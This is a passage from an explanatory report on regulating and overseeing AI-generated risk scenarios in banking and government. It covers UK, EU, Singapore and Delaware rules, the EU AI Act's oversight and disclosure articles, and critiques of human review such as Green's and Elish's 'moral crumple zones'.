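SS1/23 has five principles, on identifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways of limiting model risk. The last includes overlays, which the bank must justify and document. The bank must also make a senior executive responsible for the whole framework. Complex decision rules that don't count as models may still need similar controls if they materially affect business decisions, so a British bank should at least consider whether its screening rules qualify.

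The wider definition brings practical difficulties. At Bank of England roundtables in February 2026, regulated firms warned that traditional validation "wouldn't be sustainable" as AI agents spread, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. The firms have an interest in saying this because they would have to pay for the validation, but having to revalidate a system after every supplier update is a real problem.

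In the EU, the most relevant expectations concern stress testing rather than AI. Under the European Banking Authority's 2018 guidelines on stress testing, a bank's management body is responsible for the programme, and its members should be able to challenge the choice of scenarios and the main assumptions. A board therefore can't leave the scenario to a model or to the analyst who ran it. The European Central Bank's guide to internal models now has a section on machine learning, but the guide covers models that banks use to calculate capital requirements, so it would rarely apply to a scenario.

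Singapore's approach is the most explicit about AI. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on guidelines for all financial institutions that would cover generative AI and AI agents. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it. A language model that drafts forty recession scenarios for an analyst to choose from would rate lower on reliance than one whose single draft goes straight to the committee.

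A bank that operates in all these jurisdictions could write one procedure that meets the strictest expectation in each. The procedure would give the scenario an owner, have someone independent validate it, and have the board question it.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. It applies to "high-risk" systems, and its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The company that supplies such a system has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people who oversee it must be able to:

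- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override it
- stop the system

Under a separate article, the organisation that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The Act's reference to automation bias is unusual for a law, but making reviewers aware of the bias may not help much, since warnings made little difference in the experiments on reviewers. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) criticises the Act more broadly for assuming without evidence that oversight is effective, and for leaving standards bodies to define what oversight requires.

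None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit checks and the pricing of life and health insurance
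- 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts

These dates are fixed, so a company shouldn't count on another delay if technical standards are late.

Most internal scenario work will probably stay outside the high-risk category even then. Classification depends on the intended use, as Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains, and Annex III mainly lists uses that affect individuals. A bank that asks how its office loans would fare in a recession isn't judging any person's creditworthiness, and the manufacturer that planned for a blockade wasn't hiring, grading or insuring anyone.

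The answer could change if the bank turned its recession scenario into an AI tool that lowered the credit scores of individual borrowers in vulnerable industries. The tool would be assessing people's creditworthiness, which Annex III covers. The bank might still claim an exemption for systems that don't materially influence a decision. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* gives two of the grounds for this exemption: the system performs a narrow procedural task, or it improves work that a person has already completed. A tool that changed people's scores would have trouble meeting either, and the exemption isn't available at all for systems that profile individuals.

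Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required organisations to disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform people about matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A ministry that publishes AI-generated drought scenarios could therefore leave out this disclosure if an official has reviewed them and the ministry takes editorial responsibility. This exemption gives human review a legal effect, but it also gives the ministry a reason to arrange a quick and superficial review.

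### What directors owe the company

Company law governs how directors use a scenario more than the scenario itself. In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, skill and diligence. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's main risks, and then pay attention to what it reports. Liability is hard to establish in Delaware courts, and directors who made an informed decision in good faith are well protected even if it turns out badly.

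Directors can rely on staff and advisers, and presumably on software, but they can't hand over the decision. If a board approved a factory based on an AI-generated scenario, minutes that recorded the board's questions and the answers would be much better evidence of care than minutes that recorded only its approval.

### Does a required reviewer protect anyone?

Ben Green argued against such requirements in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms used by public bodies, and found two faults. People mostly can't do what the policies expect, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and overruling only those. Because the policies assume that people can, they also make it easier for governments to justify using flawed algorithms.

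Appointing a reviewer could leave an organisation worse off if it then tests less. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank without a reviewer tests its scenario system thoroughly, and 1 in 100 of the scenarios that reach the committee contains a serious error. The bank then appoints a reviewer and cuts back on testing because somebody will be checking anyway, and the system's error rate rises to 5 in 100. If the reviewer catches half of the errors, 2.5 in 100 still reach the committee. The reviewer would have to catch 80% to bring the rate back to 1 in 100. If the bank had kept up its testing, the same reviewer would have cut the rate from 1 in 100 to 0.5 in 100.

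Green proposes moving the burden of proof to the institution. A public body would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works, then submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. A company could apply the first step to its scenarios by testing its reviewers with planted errors before relying on them.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people who work with automated systems, including reviewers, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light went out when the system sent a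 signal to close a valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. It was stuck open, and they received much of the early blame.

An analyst who approves AI-generated scenarios could end up in the same position. The analyst may not have chosen the model, the severity range or the deadline, but the analyst's name will be in the record when losses occur. Naming a person beside each judgement is still good practice, provided that person had time to check the figure and the power to change it.

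Defenders of human review can reply that both arguments are objections to bad review. Elish's cases don't imply that a plant would be safer without operators, and Green's evidence is about what people manage under present arrangements. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) take roughly this position in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They agree that an overseer's presence doesn't make oversight reliable, and add that long use of AI wears down the skills an overseer needs. But they conclude that developers and employers should design systems and working practices around overseers' needs, and treat those needs as no less important than the AI's abilities. This is a position paper about AI agents, so it doesn't show that the approach works for scenarios.

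An organisation has good reason to name a reviewer even if that person misses half the mistakes. The committee needs someone it can question about the reasons for a scenario's assumptions and tell to revise the scenario. But an organisation that relies on this reason shouldn't also claim that the scenario has been thoroughly checked.

### Accountability or a person in the loop?

Some financial officials now put less weight on having a person approve each output. In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested that maintaining overall accountability was more important (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). The FSB's June consultation took a similar approach. Its 12 proposed practices are aimed at boards and senior managers, according to Shaping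 Tomorrow.

Shaping Tomorrow overstates the position of supervisors in general when it presents such developments as regulators conceding that human oversight can't keep up with AI agents. The warnings from the February roundtables came from firms, and the OCC still wants human oversight built into banks' work. The concern is also mainly about speed. A reviewer has no time to approve each decision when an agent makes many a minute, but a committee may need only three scenarios a year and can easily have a person examine each one. The officials' point applies better to the hundreds of drafts behind those three, because nobody can read them all and someone has to answer for how the bank chooses among them.

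Holding senior executives accountable would also partly answer Elish's objection. A chief risk officer decides how many analysts to employ, how much testing to pay for and when a scenario is ready, so it is fairer to blame that person than the analyst. Britain's Senior Managers Regime already makes named executives personally answerable to regulators for their part of a firm. Shaping Tomorrow notes that the regime is weak when applied to AI because it assumes the executive can understand and answer for the decision.

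Accountability is also harder to enforce for scenarios. Executives accountable for a payment system will hear about its failures within hours, but the recession in a stress scenario may never happen, so an executive could approve poor scenarios for a whole career without having to answer for one. To enforce accountability, a supervisor or board has to ask about the scenarios while they are in use, and it needs someone who has examined them closely enough to answer.
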